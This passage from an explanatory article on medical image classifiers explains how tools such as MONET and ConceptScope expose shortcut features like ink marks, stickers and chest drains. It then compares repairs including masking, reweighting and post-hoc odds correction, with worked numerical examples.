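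This method can find a bias without any classifier, but it depends on CLIP to decide what belongs to the class. If CLIP associates turtles with beaches strongly enough, blanking out the beach will lower the match, and the program may count sand as part of the turtle. The threshold for a bias is also relative, set at one standard deviation above the average for the class's context features, so the program will flag some features even in a fairly balanced dataset.

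Choi and Lim found that ConceptScope identified labelled features better than captions did. BLIP-2's captions had an F1 score of 0.64 for objects but only 0.37 for the backgrounds in Waterbirds. F1 combines the share of features found with the share of claims that were correct. B2T may therefore miss some backgrounds, because it can't extract one that the captions leave out.

General models are also weaker on medical images. *SketchXplain* (2026) left CLIP scores out of its skin-lesion evaluation because CLIP had not been trained on medical images, which made the scores unreliable. MONET addresses this with a CLIP-type model trained on more than 100,000 pairs of skin pictures and text from medical articles and textbooks. An article from the developers' university, the Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024), reports that MONET labels medical features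 about as well as models trained on smaller hand-labelled datasets.

Its developers used it to compare the malignant and benign pictures in the ISIC archive, a collection of more than 70,000 images. The term most strongly associated with benign pictures was "orange sticker". Doctors had used the stickers largely on children, whose lesions are mostly harmless. Like the percentages that Agarwal and colleagues calculated for "marker" and "clip", this finding describes the data rather than any particular classifier.

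To test whether MONET could also explain a classifier's mistakes, the developers planted correlations between malignancy and one of five skin features, such as crust. They sorted the test pictures into 40 groups by appearance and had MONET list the terms that distinguished each group with many errors. They counted a success if the planted feature appeared near the top of any of these lists:

| | First term | First two terms | First three terms |
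|---|---|---|---|
| MONET | 59% | 80% | 89% |
| General CLIP | 27% | 52% | 66% |

MONET clearly did better than CLIP, but both models' figures are inflated because about 20 groups had many errors, which gave the program about 20 chances to name the right feature. Drawing terms at random from a list of 48, the number in the developers' main vocabulary, would have succeeded about 34%, 57% and 73% of the time. The planted features were also medical ones, so the test doesn't measure how often MONET would detect ink or stickers.

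ISIC's public *MILK10k Benchmark* now includes MONET's scores, with one for pen ink and skin markings for every picture. Developers can use this score to check whether ink is correlated with a diagnosis. But the scores are part of the input data, so a classifier could also learn from them directly, which would make it easier to use ink as a shortcut.

### Repairing the classifier

Once a word has revealed an artefact, researchers can try removing that artefact from the pictures. Wegley and colleagues have published masks that mark the pixels covered by ink, rulers, hair and vignetting. Software can fill those pixels with imitation skin, but if 70% of the malignant pictures then contain a filled patch, the classifier may learn to recognise the patches. Filling similar areas in pictures without ink would guard against this.

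Another option is to balance the artefact. In the invented hospital, a developer could count each of the 100 marked benign pictures seven times and each of the 900 unmarked ones a third of a time. That gives 700 marked and 300 unmarked, the same proportions as for the malignant lesions, so the ink no longer predicts the diagnosis. The drawback is that the classifier learns what marked benign lesions look like from just 100 photographs.

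Kina and Petersen correct the output instead. They argue that a classifier with a shortcut adjusts its scores to how common the disease is in each group, and that one can undo this adjustment afterwards. In the ink example, the odds of malignancy are 700 to 100 among marked lesions, or 7, and 300 to 900 among unmarked ones, or 1/3. Dividing each lesion's odds by the odds for its group removes the effect of the ink. The odds for the marked mole with a regular border fall from 3 to 3/7, a probability of 30%. The odds for an unmarked lesion with an irregular border rise from 0.78 to 7/3, a probability of 70%. The labels now follow the border, and accuracy is 70% at both clinics.

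Their real results show the same pattern. Before the correction, the AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.995 when drains matched the diagnosis and 0.226 when they contradicted it. Afterwards it was 0.73 in both cases, so the network had evidently learned something about lungs as well as drains. A lower score on familiar data therefore doesn't mean that a repair has failed. However, the correction requires a person or another program to determine whether each new patient has a drain.

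Kina and Petersen did not test explanations. Their correction does not change the classifier's weights, so an explainer attached to the classifier would still return "chest drain" even though the corrected score no longer depends on the drain in the same way. An explanation of the corrected score would have to cover the correction too.

Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, measured a classifier's reliance on an artefact as well as its accuracy. In their system, doctors describe what they need and a coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, writes and trains the classifier. For pneumothorax, the doctors said in their request that drains could mislead the classifier. After the repair, the partial correlation used to measure reliance on drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms that were on pictures with drains fell from 40% to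 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains had no influence. AUROC on pictures without drains improved in every patient group tested.

The repaired classifier was also better at locating the disease than general medical models in all five outside datasets. This is encouraging, but it doesn't compare the classifier before and after the repair, and location alone can't identify which feature the classifier uses. The classifier still missed many cases, detecting 68% of pneumothoraces in patients without drains and 55% in patients with them.

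People can also use the explanation to repair the classifier. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* describes a method by Yan and colleagues that converts a skin classifier's features into scores for named concepts, so that users can find and remove the confounding ones. Kim and colleagues use B2T's keywords to sort the training pictures into groups, then retrain the classifier, focusing on the groups where it performs worst, much as the developers of DEXTER and UNBOX did.

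Whichever repair a developer chooses, the explanation used to check it has to come from a method that could have exposed the original problem. For the marked mole, the generator trained on doctors' sentences would write "irregular border" about a malignant label both before and after the repair, so its output can't show whether anything has changed. A method with "ink mark" in its concept bank should stop returning that phrase after the repair. If it does but accuracy at the second clinic stays at 50%, the classifier may now rely on the rulers instead.
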